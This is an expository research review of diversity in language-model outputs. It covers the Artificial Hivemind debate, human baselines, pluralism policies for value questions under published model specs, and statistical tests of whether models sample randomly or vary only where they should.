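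For a human baseline, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written. Asked to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, they suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. Five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper were Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Overall, the researchers' answers varied more than those of the three models tested against them. Zhang and colleagues treat this human variety as a rough lower bound for people in general, because all eight work or study at one institution. But the eight also knew what the benchmark measures, which may have made them more inventive than ordinary respondents.

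The models roughly matched human variety when they had their earlier answers in context and had to give a different one. They can therefore produce other answers, but plain resampling seldom yields them. Separate users asking the same question are effectively resampling the model, so each usually gets its most common answer.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues make the broadest claim of this kind. They argue that models repeat themselves, that different models converge on the same ideas, and that this "Artificial Hivemind" could make human thought more uniform over time. They took 100 prompts from Infinity-Chat, their collection of open-ended user queries, after people had confirmed that each prompt was open-ended. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each of more than 70 models, with a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9, then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs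 of a model's answers to a prompt.

In 79% of cases this average exceeded 0.8. Answers to unrelated prompts, which served as the baseline, scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Similarity between different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models even wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." (Both were Qwen models from one company, so that match is less surprising than it looks.)

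For the best-known result, Jiang and colleagues pooled 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and plotted them. They describe two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

### One river instead of two clusters

Schaeffer and colleagues challenged this description in September 2026. They collected 50 metaphors on each of twelve topics from 15 mostly newer models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The original researchers also shared 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 of their models.

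A two-dimensional plot can make metaphors appear to form few clusters because it discards most of the differences between them. The plots preserved 35% of the variance in the new time metaphors and 18% in the original ones. The number of clusters also depends as much on the method as on the metaphors. Clustering algorithms that used many more dimensions found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic in the new data, depending on the algorithm. On the original time metaphors, they found 4, 5 or more than 40 at the main settings, and exactly two at some coarser settings.

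The labels are more informative. Claude Fable 5 read every response and recorded each thing to which it compared time.

| Time is a... | Newer models, all 750 responses | Newer models, the 617 with a single metaphor | Original models, all 2,150 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
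| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Effective number of metaphors | 6.23 | 1.86 | 7.11 |

The effective number drops from 6.23 to 1.86 because 132 of the 750 responses, all from five of the 15 models, offered several metaphors each. The 6.23 figure is based on all 1,229 mentions, so a response with seven metaphors counts seven times. Similarly, in the original data, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long brainstorming lists that supplied 37% of all mentions, and without that model the effective number falls from 7.11 to 2.05.

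Both figures are correct. The 6.23 measures the variety of all the metaphors in the responses, including those deep in a list, while the 1.86 measures the variety users would see if each received only the single metaphor the prompt requested.

Schaeffer and colleagues are right that weaving isn't a second main cluster. But their correction makes the answers to this prompt look more uniform than the original description did, because only one idea dominates. The result also holds for newer models, and an independent relabelling of 100 responses matched the original labels in every case on whether a river was present.

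However, time is an extreme topic, so the river metaphor is a poor guide to how models typically respond to open-ended prompts. In a sample of 100 responses per topic, the most common idea accounted for 68% of metaphors about time and 72% of those about change, but only 24% of those about food and 23% of those about nature. The effective number of ideas ranged from 1.6 to 4.9.

### What the similarity scores mean

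A similarity of 0.8 looks extreme next to a baseline of 0.1 to 0.2 because the baseline compares answers to different prompts, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what more oxygen in the air would do. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt would be more alike than that, whether people or models wrote them.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose a stricter baseline that uses pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. They identified such pairs in the original researchers' data by using Claude's idea labels for 15 prompts and by clustering the embeddings for 50.

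| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| To different prompts | 0.11 | About 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by label | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by cluster | 0.72 | 32% |

Among all same-prompt pairs, 28% to 44% exceeded 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues treat as a sign of convergence. Pairs with different ideas, such as a river and a thief, can also pass it easily, and the excess over this stricter baseline is modest. Schaeffer and colleagues also give a larger ratio of two to three, by comparing their baseline with the 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues measured. That comparison is less controlled because the 61.2% refers to pairs from the same model, drawn with a different sampling method, while the different-idea pairs come from many models.

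The stricter baseline may be too high. It consists of model answers, so it includes any style that models share on a topic, and subtracting it could hide some real homogeneity.

A second statistic in the original paper has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and found that they came from about eight models on average. That number would be one if every model had its own distinct style, and about 22 of the 25 models if the models were indistinguishable, since the 50 answers would then be a random draw. Nobody has worked out what number to expect if the answers varied enough.

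The evidence for sameness within a model is stronger. Schaeffer and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.805 between metaphors from the same newer model, which matches the earlier result. Based on their figures, about 56% of the spread in the pooled metaphors lies within models and 44% between them, averaged over the twelve topics. Switching models therefore adds some variety, as measured by embeddings, though part of it may only be a difference in length or format.

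Jiang and colleagues posted a revision of their paper on 6 October 2026, a week after the critique. The revision keeps the two clusters and the call for changes to training, and it doesn't cite the critique. They acknowledge among its limitations that the contrast between rivers and weavers may oversimplify creative expression and that embeddings may miss some of its variety.

### Whether people would vary more

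Neither side has human answers to the Infinity-Chat prompts, although the worry about human thought depends on comparing the models' answers with people's. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and a hundred people might choose it nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts online but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

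Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, avoided this obstacle by using OpenAssistant2, an existing collection of conversations written by volunteers. They selected 390 prompts in 13 languages, with about three human answers each, and sampled 50 answers per prompt from 23 open models.

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From one model | 0.857 |
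| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because resampling one model is not equivalent to asking several people. Those rows differ by 0.093, and the gap appeared in every language except Basque. The gap between one model and several people also matters in practice, since many people consult the same model. It persisted with two other embedding models and with a measure of overlapping letter sequences.

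Length could explain part of the difference, because the models wrote about four times as much as the people. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and found nearly the same gap between one model and several people. This control is crude, since it compares complete human answers with the openings of model answers. The prompts are also general chat requests, and cosine similarity doesn't count distinct ideas. The study makes it more likely that models vary less than people, but it can't show whether people would write about rivers less often.

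Anyone who collects new human answers should take precautions. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of their 114 participants because they failed attention checks or responded suspiciously fast. They then repeated their main comparison with answers that other researchers had collected in person before language models became popular.

### Whether a different prompt is enough

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which removes tokens whose probability is too low relative to the most probable one. At a temperature of 2, 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, and they concluded that more general solutions are needed in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method proves little about others, particularly since a reanalysis of the original human evaluations of min-p found no gain in diversity. They add that Jiang and colleagues don't test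 any change to training.

They then tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on all twelve topics and 15 models. The best one cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery and raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 44 to 120. Effective rank applies the effective-number formula to the directions in which the embeddings spread, so it rises when they spread over more directions.

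Effective rank is a poor measure of how much ideas vary, because minor differences around one idea can point in many directions. When it is computed within models, the time metaphors are the second most varied of the twelve topics, even though four in five of them contain a river.

The effect was smaller when measured by idea labels. With the two strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The share of answers that fitted no common idea rose from 20% to around 40%. This might mean the answers were more original or more muddled, but nobody rated their quality. The test shows that rewording can change the similarity scores without further training, but it's weak evidence that users would get more good ideas. NoveltyBench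 similarly found that a general instruction to give novel answers helped only marginally.

### A procedure for testing variety

A useful test of creative variety needs fewer models and more careful labels than most of these studies had.

1. List the elements that should vary, such as the plot of a story or the image in a metaphor, and leave out those the user wouldn't care about.
2. Draw the same number of independent answers from each model, in separate conversations.
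3. Label each element without knowing which model wrote the answer. Include a label for "unclear", and have a second person label a sample.
4. Collect the same number of human answers to the same prompt, one from each person.
5. Report the top share and the effective number for each element.

If an answer contains several ideas, the tester should count either the first one or all of them, and report which. If there are no human answers to compare against, an earlier version of the model can serve as a baseline, but that comparison can show only whether variety has changed, not whether there is enough.

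Suppose we collect 20 stories from a model and 20 from people, all written for the prompt "Write a bedtime story about a lost toy." The results below are invented.

| Element | Model: top share | Model: effective number | People: top share | People: effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The toy | 80% | 2.0 | 35% | 5.7 |
| The ending | 100% | 1.0 | 70% | 2.2 |
| The child's name | 30% | 6.2 | 10% | 18.7 |

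The model nearly always writes about a teddy bear, which people do much less often. It returns the toy to its owner in 100% of its stories, but most people also end the story that way, so this lack of variation is a smaller fault than it looks. Names are the least important of these features, and they vary the most. With only 20 stories, the 95% interval for the 80% figure is about 56% to 94%, so small differences between models would not be meaningful.

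Quality needs to be measured separately because incoherent answers can also vary widely. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers on NoveltyBench but had lower utility than Gemma 2 27B, which gave fewer than half as many different answers. Davey and colleagues found that Gemma 3 270M looked varied in Japanese and Basque because it produced incoherent strings of characters.

Automatic quality scores are least reliable when answers are similarly good, which is when this check needs them. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 15 responses to each of 50 prompts. Scores from reward models and judge models correlated less well with the average human rating among responses that people found similarly good. Some of that drop is expected because correlations shrink when the range of quality narrows, but it is still a reason not to rely on small differences in score. It is safer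 to have people judge whether each answer does what the prompt asks, then compute the variety of the answers that pass and report how many failed.

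## What may vary when the question is about values

Suppose a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal. The earlier classification puts this prompt under advice or opinions, so the view may differ from sample to sample. But a reader who sees one confident answer may take it for the model's settled judgment, when another seed would have produced the opposite. Whether a model should have a settled judgment on euthanasia is also a question about values, and there are good reasons on several sides.

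### Four things that can differ

Two answers to a value question can differ in their wording, the considerations they raise, the range of views they present and the verdict they reach. Here are ten invented samples on euthanasia.

| Samples | Considerations raised | Views presented | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | The patient's right to choose; relief from pain | Supporters' only | Legalise |
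| 4, 5 | The patient's right to choose; open rules instead of secret practice | Supporters' only | Legalise |
| 6, 7, 8 | Pressure on old and disabled people; mistaken diagnoses | Opponents' only | Don't legalise |
| 9, 10 | Pressure on old and disabled people; the doctor's duty to preserve life | Opponents' only | Don't legalise |

Samples 1 and 2 differ only in wording. Sample 4 has the same verdict but one different argument. Sample 6 differs from all three in its arguments, the side it presents and its verdict.

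Suppose a second model also gives ten answers, each of which gives equal space to the patient's right to choose and the pressure on old and disabled people, and leaves the decision to the reader. To compare the models, a tester scores an answer +1 if it argues only for legalisation, −1 if it argues only against, and 0 if it gives both sides equal weight.

| Measure | Ten one-sided answers | Ten balanced answers |
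|---|---|---|
| Average position | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of position | 1 | 0 |
| Entropy of the verdicts | 0.69 | 0 |
| Readers who see both sides | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A report that gave only the average would describe both models as neutral. But each user normally reads one answer, so the first model's bias cancels out across its users, not for any one of them. This cancelling has some value, because a model that always argued for legalisation would push every reader the same way, which could matter in a referendum. Random pushes roughly offset each other, but only if both sets of arguments are equally persuasive, and the offsetting does little for a reader who was misled.

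The range of considerations and the verdict can also vary separately. A model could present both sides in all ten samples and still come down in favour in six and against in four. Clustering whole answers would blur this distinction, because balanced answers that take no side could end up in separate clusters if they mention different arguments. The tester should therefore list the considerations and label the verdict separately, with "no verdict" as one of the labels.

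### Four policies and their costs

Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024), which distinguishes three ways for a model to serve people with different values. *Overton pluralism* means presenting the whole range of reasonable views in each answer. (The Overton window is the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time.) *Steerable pluralism* means the model can take on a particular perspective on request. *Distributional pluralism* means the model gives each view as often as some chosen population does. A fourth policy is to give everyone the same verdict.

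The case for a stable verdict rests on fairness and predictability. If two daughters of dying patients ask the same question, it is hard to justify telling one that euthanasia is a right and the other that it is wrong just because the random seeds differed. A stable verdict is also easier to criticise, because critics know that other users get it too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for its models, makes the related point that people need to understand how an AI treats them before they can identify unfairness and object to it. The objection is that millions of people then hear one view on a matter where they reasonably differ. Fairness does not require the model to give a verdict, because withholding it from everyone also treats users equally.

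Overton pluralism gives all readers the same range of reasonable views and leaves the judgment to them, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable. If the range is too wide, the answer gives weight to unsupported views, and if it is too narrow, it excludes minorities. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a test called "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on both sides.

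The ten one-sided answers show why this test has to apply to each answer separately. Suppose that 95% of the favoured side and 5% of the other side approve of each one. Averaged over all ten, approval is 50% on both sides, even though every answer fails the test. A balanced answer that 80% of each side approves of meets the equality condition by itself. One limit of the test is that people may withhold approval from an answer that leaves out a false claim they believe.

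Distributional pluralism is the only one of the three that requires verdicts to vary between samples. If 60% of a population favours legalisation, 30% opposes it and 10% is unsure, ten samples should divide roughly six, three and one. This is useful to a researcher trying out a survey question on a model, and it keeps minority views in the outputs. But a user who wants advice gets a view drawn at random, without learning how likely each view was to be drawn. Someone must also choose which population to copy, and if 30% of that population holds a prejudice, the model would express it in three answers out of ten. Most users would learn more if every answer reported the 60%, 30% and 10% split, with the reasons people give. Sorensen and colleagues also present evidence that standard alignment training may reduce distributional pluralism, which the next section discusses.

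Steerable pluralism suits people who want help reasoning from commitments they already have. A Catholic and a secular humanist who each have a dying parent may want different guidance, and they may not want a survey of opinion. The main objection is that the model may just return users' opinions to them with better arguments. The risk is greater if the model has to infer the user's values, for example from a name or dialect, because the inference may rest on a stereotype. Users can avoid this by explicitly requesting a perspective, but the model may still flatter them.

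These policies make different predictions, which a tester can check.

| Policy | Two samples for the same user | Answers to users with different values |
|---|---|---|
| Stable verdict | Same verdict | Same verdict |
| Range of views in each answer | Same range | Same range |
| Verdicts in proportion to a population | Verdicts may differ | Verdicts may differ, but not because of the user |
| Adaptation to the user | Same verdict | Verdicts may differ |

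Resampling alone can't detect whether a model adapts its answers to the user, because it holds the prompt fixed. The tester also has to change what the prompt reveals about the user and compare the results with the variation between ordinary resamples.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a model asked about the legality of euthanasia should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". It should give plain answers where no valid opposing view exists, for instance that slavery and genocide are wrong, and it should answer factual questions from the evidence. When it describes several views, it should give each one attention according to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it.

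This amounts to Overton pluralism by default, but users and developers can steer the model toward a particular view. A user can ask for an argument for any position, such as limiting buildings to three storeys. A developer can have the model answer as an opponent of affirmative action.

OpenAI's rules on objectivity do not explicitly limit how much samples may differ, but the examples imply a limit. For "Do you believe in affirmative action?", OpenAI gives two acceptable replies. In one, the model disclaims any opinion and offers to present several perspectives, and in the other, it summarises the arguments on each side and asks what the user thinks. So the considerations and the range of views may vary between samples, as long as no answer gives a verdict.

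A third example does allow the verdict to vary. When a user insists that the model pick a side, the acceptable reply is that it is flipping an imaginary coin, which lands on "YES". A fair coin would land on "NO" in about half the samples, but a model that only writes about flipping one could land on "YES" every time.

OpenAI comes closer to addressing consistency in its March 2026 explanation. It says that specific guidance "reduces variation across similar prompts" and makes behaviour easier to understand. This claim is about different prompts, not repeated samples of one prompt. OpenAI also says that only explicit instructions should override defaults such as objectivity, so that users can see a change of stance.

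OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the document is now organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision changes some defaults and explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of a user's preferences. This guidance makes it more important to test how models adapt to users, since a model that remembers a user's politics could adjust its answer on euthanasia without being asked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. He reads the guidance on context as telling models to adjust to what they know of a user without overgeneralising.

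Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly directs Claude, by default, to give balanced information on contested questions and not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues such as abortion. Claude should still state plainly what the evidence makes clear. Its values and personality should also stay the same across contexts, but this requirement doesn't settle whether two samples may weigh a hard case differently. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action.

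Models don't always follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about intended behaviour and reports consistency gaps of up to 20%. Adherence is separate from consistency between samples, since a model can break a rule of neutrality in the same way every time.

### How steady a forced verdict is

There is little direct evidence on how often a current model changes its verdict between samples, but an election test from October 2026 allows a rough estimate. Convovo, a research and design studio, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

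These percentages pool all the races, so they don't directly measure agreement between two answers about the same race. They do set a lower limit on it. If the chance of picking the Democrat were 0.97 in every race, two samples would name the same party with probability

0.97² + 0.03² = 0.94

If the chance varied between races but still averaged 0.97, agreement would be higher, because stronger leanings in some races would raise agreement more than weaker leanings in others would lower it. So if new samples behave like the published ones, GPT-6.1 Sol should pick the same party again at least 94% of the time on average, and Grok at least 85%.

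GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok each favored one party fairly steadily, and they picked the same candidate in less than 10% of races. Random picks would have been more evenly split, since a fair coin tossed 500 times almost always gives between 43% and 57% heads. The picks also didn't follow local opinion. In heavily Republican districts, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 cases, and in heavily Democratic ones, Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72. Most users who demanded a name would have got the same party as other users of that model and the opposite party from users of the other one.

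The test doesn't show how either model answers by default, because the prompt ruled out a balanced reply. OpenAI said that the developer interface used for the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The models also searched the web, and Bot Mutiny reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in Grok's search results for 39% of its answers. Some of the partisanship may therefore come from the sources each model retrieved. A proper resampling test would repeat the search for every sample and record how often different sources led to a different pick.

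### Seventy thousand scenarios that divide models

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment to find cases in which models resolve conflicts between values differently. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. They also produced versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

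Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), then scored all twelve answers on both. Disagreement was measured as the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever value had the larger spread. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which guarantees that at least two models are 3 or more points apart. Most of the models disagreed substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios.

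This is disagreement between models, not between samples from one model. With one answer per model, a single scenario can't show that the models differ. Suppose all twelve were copies of one model that scored 1 half the time and 5 the other half. Their twelve answers would exceed the disagreement threshold more than 95% of the time. The full set of scenarios is better evidence of lasting differences, because the models show consistent patterns across it. Claude models tend to prioritize ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok tend to prioritize efficiency. Researchers would have to resample each model on the same scenarios to find out how much of the remaining disagreement comes from sampling. The 70,000 scenarios also don't indicate how often models disagree in ordinary use, since the researchers built them to cause conflict.

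Zhang and colleagues then tested whether disagreement reveals faults in the rules. Three judge models checked answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, and an answer failed if most of them rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Result | Random scenarios | Scenarios that divide OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five fails | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

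The result in the top row follows partly from the variation itself, because five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one. The bottom row is more informative because, if the rules were clear, a wide range of answers should usually include an acceptable one. A scenario on which all five fail therefore suggests that the rules conflict or are too vague. In one such scenario, about charging different prices in regions with different incomes, one answer stressed social equity and another stressed the market. Zhang and colleagues count both as departures from objectivity, and note that what counts as objective is open to interpretation.

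The judges often disagreed, which weakens these figures. Any two of them agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several judges after allowing for chance, was 0.42 (1 would be perfect agreement). A tester who uses a model to label answers as neutral or partisan can expect similar disagreement over the labels and should check them against the judgments of people from each side of the dispute.

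### Facts that should stay fixed

A question about values usually involves facts, and these should stay the same across outputs whatever else varies. An argument for legalising euthanasia and an argument against it should both give 2002 as the year the Dutch law came into force.

Predictions need more care, because people often dispute them for political reasons even when the question is empirical. Whether higher taxes on the wealthy would raise revenue is an empirical question, though whether they are fair also depends on values. If the evidence on revenue is mixed, every sample should say so. A model that confidently predicts a gain in one sample and a loss in the next misrepresents the evidence both times, even if its errors average out.

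A factual question is still factual when it becomes politically controversial. All five OpenAI models in the stress test refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see a conflict with the rules that let users request any point on the spectrum of opinion, and they note that vaccine safety has become politically contested. The instructions do conflict, but whether a vaccine does more harm than good is still a matter of evidence. Reasonable people who agree on every medical fact can still disagree about whether a government may require vaccination, which is a question about values.

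Answers can also differ in which facts they leave out. In another scenario, a parent wanted a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge, OpenAI's o3, accepted such a curriculum because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it on the grounds that omitting well-established science made the curriculum inaccurate as a whole. The earlier test for omissions works here too, if it covers the reader's conclusions as well as their actions. An answer on euthanasia that describes the Dutch law as letting doctors end a life on request has to mention the conditions, but it can leave out the year of the law.

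For a general-purpose chatbot, giving a range of views in each answer seems the best default. It treats users alike without pushing them all towards one conclusion, and users who want a particular perspective can ask for it. Under that policy, the record for the euthanasia prompt might look like this.

| Part of the answer | What may vary |
|---|---|
| Laws, dates and statistics | Nothing but the wording |
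| Disputed predictions | Nothing in the account of the evidence or its uncertainty |
| Main arguments on each side | Wording and order; every answer includes them |
| Minor considerations and examples | Which ones appear |
| Verdict | None by default; the requested side if the user asks for one |

Suppose ten samples contain no factual errors, nine include the main arguments on both sides, and two end by recommending legalisation. The tester should report all three results, because the two recommendations are a fault under this policy even if another sample argues only against legalisation and moves the average position closer to neutral. The tester should then ask the question as a supporter and as an opponent, taking ten samples each time. If the facts change or one side's arguments disappear, the model is adapting in a way that neither user asked for.

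## Making a model vary only where it should

A prompt's record lists what may vary in the answers. To check whether a model varies only those things, a tester has to turn each entry into a requirement that a batch of samples can pass or fail.

### Three requirements

| Prompt | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Which European country has fado as its national music? | At least 95% of answers mean "Portugal" | 59 samples, all correct |
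| Roll a six-sided die. | Each face comes up a sixth of the time | 60 samples, chi-square of at most 11.07 |
| Write a bedtime story about a lost toy. | Varied plots in acceptable stories | 20 samples, at least 18 acceptable, with an effective number of plots of at least 4 |

The factual requirement needs a reference answer as well as a single meaning cluster, because 59 samples that all wrongly named Spain would also form one cluster. It uses 59 samples because a model that was right only 95% of the time would get all 59 right less than 5% of the time. At the same confidence level, 20 correct samples would support a claim of only 86% accuracy, and a claim of 99% would take 299.

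For the die, the usual test is Pearson's chi-square. It compares the observed count O of each face with the expected count E:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Suppose 60 separate requests give these rolls.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2 | 5 | 9 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| Expected | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Contribution | 6.4 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 40.0 | 0 | 3.6 |

The contributions add up to 52.6. A fair die's total exceeds 11.07 in only 5% of such batches, so this model fails by a wide margin, mostly because it rolls too many fours. A fair die would still fail this test one time in twenty, so someone who tests hundreds of prompts needs a stricter limit.

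The result depends on the number of rolls. The limit of 11.07 is an approximation, and a common rule is to use it only if every expected count is at least five, which takes 30 rolls here. If the shares stay the same, chi-square grows in proportion to the number of rolls. The same lopsided shares in 12 rolls would give about 10.5 and pass. But with 10,000 rolls, the test would have about a four-in-five chance of rejecting a die that shows one face 18% of the time, a bias few board-game players would notice. The tester should therefore decide how large a bias matters before choosing the number of rolls.

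Chi-square also ignores order. A model that wrote 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 ten times over would score a perfect 0, although anyone could predict its next roll. A fair die gives exactly ten of each face only about once in 13,000 batches, so a very even result is also a warning sign.

The story requirement has to include quality, because nonsense can be varied too. Suppose 18 of 20 stories are acceptable and fall into five plots containing 8, 4, 3, 2 and 1 stories. The effective number of plots is 4.05, which just passes. If the judge merged the two rarest plots, it would be 3.6 and the model would fail. When a result is this close, the tester should draw more stories or have a second person label the plots. The tester should base the minimum on stories written by people.

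### Whether models can match stated probabilities

Most models fail the die test badly. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts about chance, in two versions each, and collected five answers to each version. Both models rolled a 4 every time and flipped heads every time. Every single answer was valid. GPT-4.1 gave its chosen face an average probability of 0.96, and asking for a "fair" die lowered this only to 0.92. (When a service shows token probabilities and the answer is one token long, a tester can read the distribution from a single call instead of drawing samples.)

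The failure extends well beyond dice. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) has 448 tasks, such as drawing a number from a named distribution, predicting the output of a random program or shuffling a short list. Each model answered each task 100 times in separate calls. The paper compares these answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap at any value between the share of answers and the share of draws at or below that value.

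Nemotron-3 Super 120B passed the most tasks, at 32.6%, and GPT-5.4 passed 15.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.8% when the test used two samples per task, 76.7% with ten and 4.7% with 100. The high pass rates with few samples mean little, because even a model that always answered with the median would pass with ten. Its gap would be 0.5, and at the benchmark's lenient cutoff the test rejects ten samples only if the gap is about two-thirds or more. With 100 samples, a gap of 0.22 is enough for rejection.

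*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) used a stricter cutoff and 1,000 samples for each of 15 distributions. When each number came from a separate call, ten of 11 models passed on none of the distributions. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in one response, the median pass rate was 7% and the best was 40%. In a single response, a model can use its earlier numbers to correct the balance, but the numbers are then no longer independent. The bias also affects practical work. Models asked to write medical exam questions with the correct option spread evenly over A, B, C and D still favoured certain positions.

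In *UnpredictaBench*, reasoning raised the pass rates of four models by only 0 to 3.5 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B's reasoning covered a range of numbers, but the model kept returning the same one. Drawing samples is a different skill from stating probabilities, which Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) test in *ProbabilityBench*.

Some researchers try to get the randomness from the model itself. In Misaki and Akiba's String Seed of Thought, the model writes a random-looking string and derives its choice from it. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models favour certain characters in these strings, which skews the choices, and proposes using two strings. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes another method, verbalized rejection sampling, in which the model accepts or rejects proposed values. This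 method improves coin flips but needs random numbers from outside the model.

If a program has to supply a random number anyway, it may as well roll the die and put the result in the prompt. *Dual-Seed Comparison* treats such help as proof that a model has only learned to talk about probability. That may be true, but it doesn't matter to a user who wants a fair die.

### Why temperature is too blunt

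Raising the temperature makes outputs more varied, but it applies the same formula to every token. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct year in a factual answer and 0.9 to a teddy bear as the lost toy in a story, with only one alternative in each case. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers both probabilities to 0.75. The stories become more varied, but the model now gets the year wrong in one answer out of four.

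Jain and colleagues measured this with five samples per prompt. The table gives the average number of functionally different answers.

| Model | Temperature | One correct answer | Creative writing | Advice or opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1.57 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 2.11 | 1.40 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2.38 | 1.89 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 2.55 | 1.87 | 1.40 |
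| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 2.68 | 2.22 | 1.61 |

At every setting, the factual answers varied more than the creative ones, which is the reverse of what users want. Most of the factual questions were hard trivia on which the models often guess, so answers to easy questions would vary less. An operator could set a different temperature for each category of prompt, but that wouldn't help with the story set in the Great Fire of London, because the same text contains a date that should stay fixed and a plot that should vary.

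### Asking for the right kind of difference

Jain and colleagues' alternative is a prompting method. The model first assigns the prompt to one of their eight categories, then receives an instruction naming the kind of difference suited to that category. For a maths problem, the instruction asks for different solution strategies and states that there is one correct answer. For a story, it asks for different creative elements. For a factual question, it allows slightly different wording but requires the same answer.

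The model can write all its responses in a single output or one at a time, with the earlier ones in its context. The table shows results for the single-output version with Claude Sonnet 4 and five responses per prompt. The middle column shows results for a general request for "different responses". Quality is the average score, on a scale of 1 to 5, that judge models gave using a checklist for each prompt.

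| Category | Different answers: plain resampling | General request | Request by category | Quality: plain resampling | Quality: request by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 3.09 | 3.26 |
| Many correct answers | 1.19 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.67 | 4.35 |
| Random generation | 2.14 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.23 | 4.37 |
| Objective problem-solving | 1.04 | 1.31 | 1.85 | 4.33 | 4.17 |
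| Subjective problem-solving or design | 1.40 | 4.40 | 4.86 | 4.76 | 4.03 |
| Encyclopedia inquiry | 1.13 | 2.00 | 2.61 | 4.45 | 3.79 |
| Creative writing | 1.47 | 3.05 | 4.20 | 4.73 | 4.60 |
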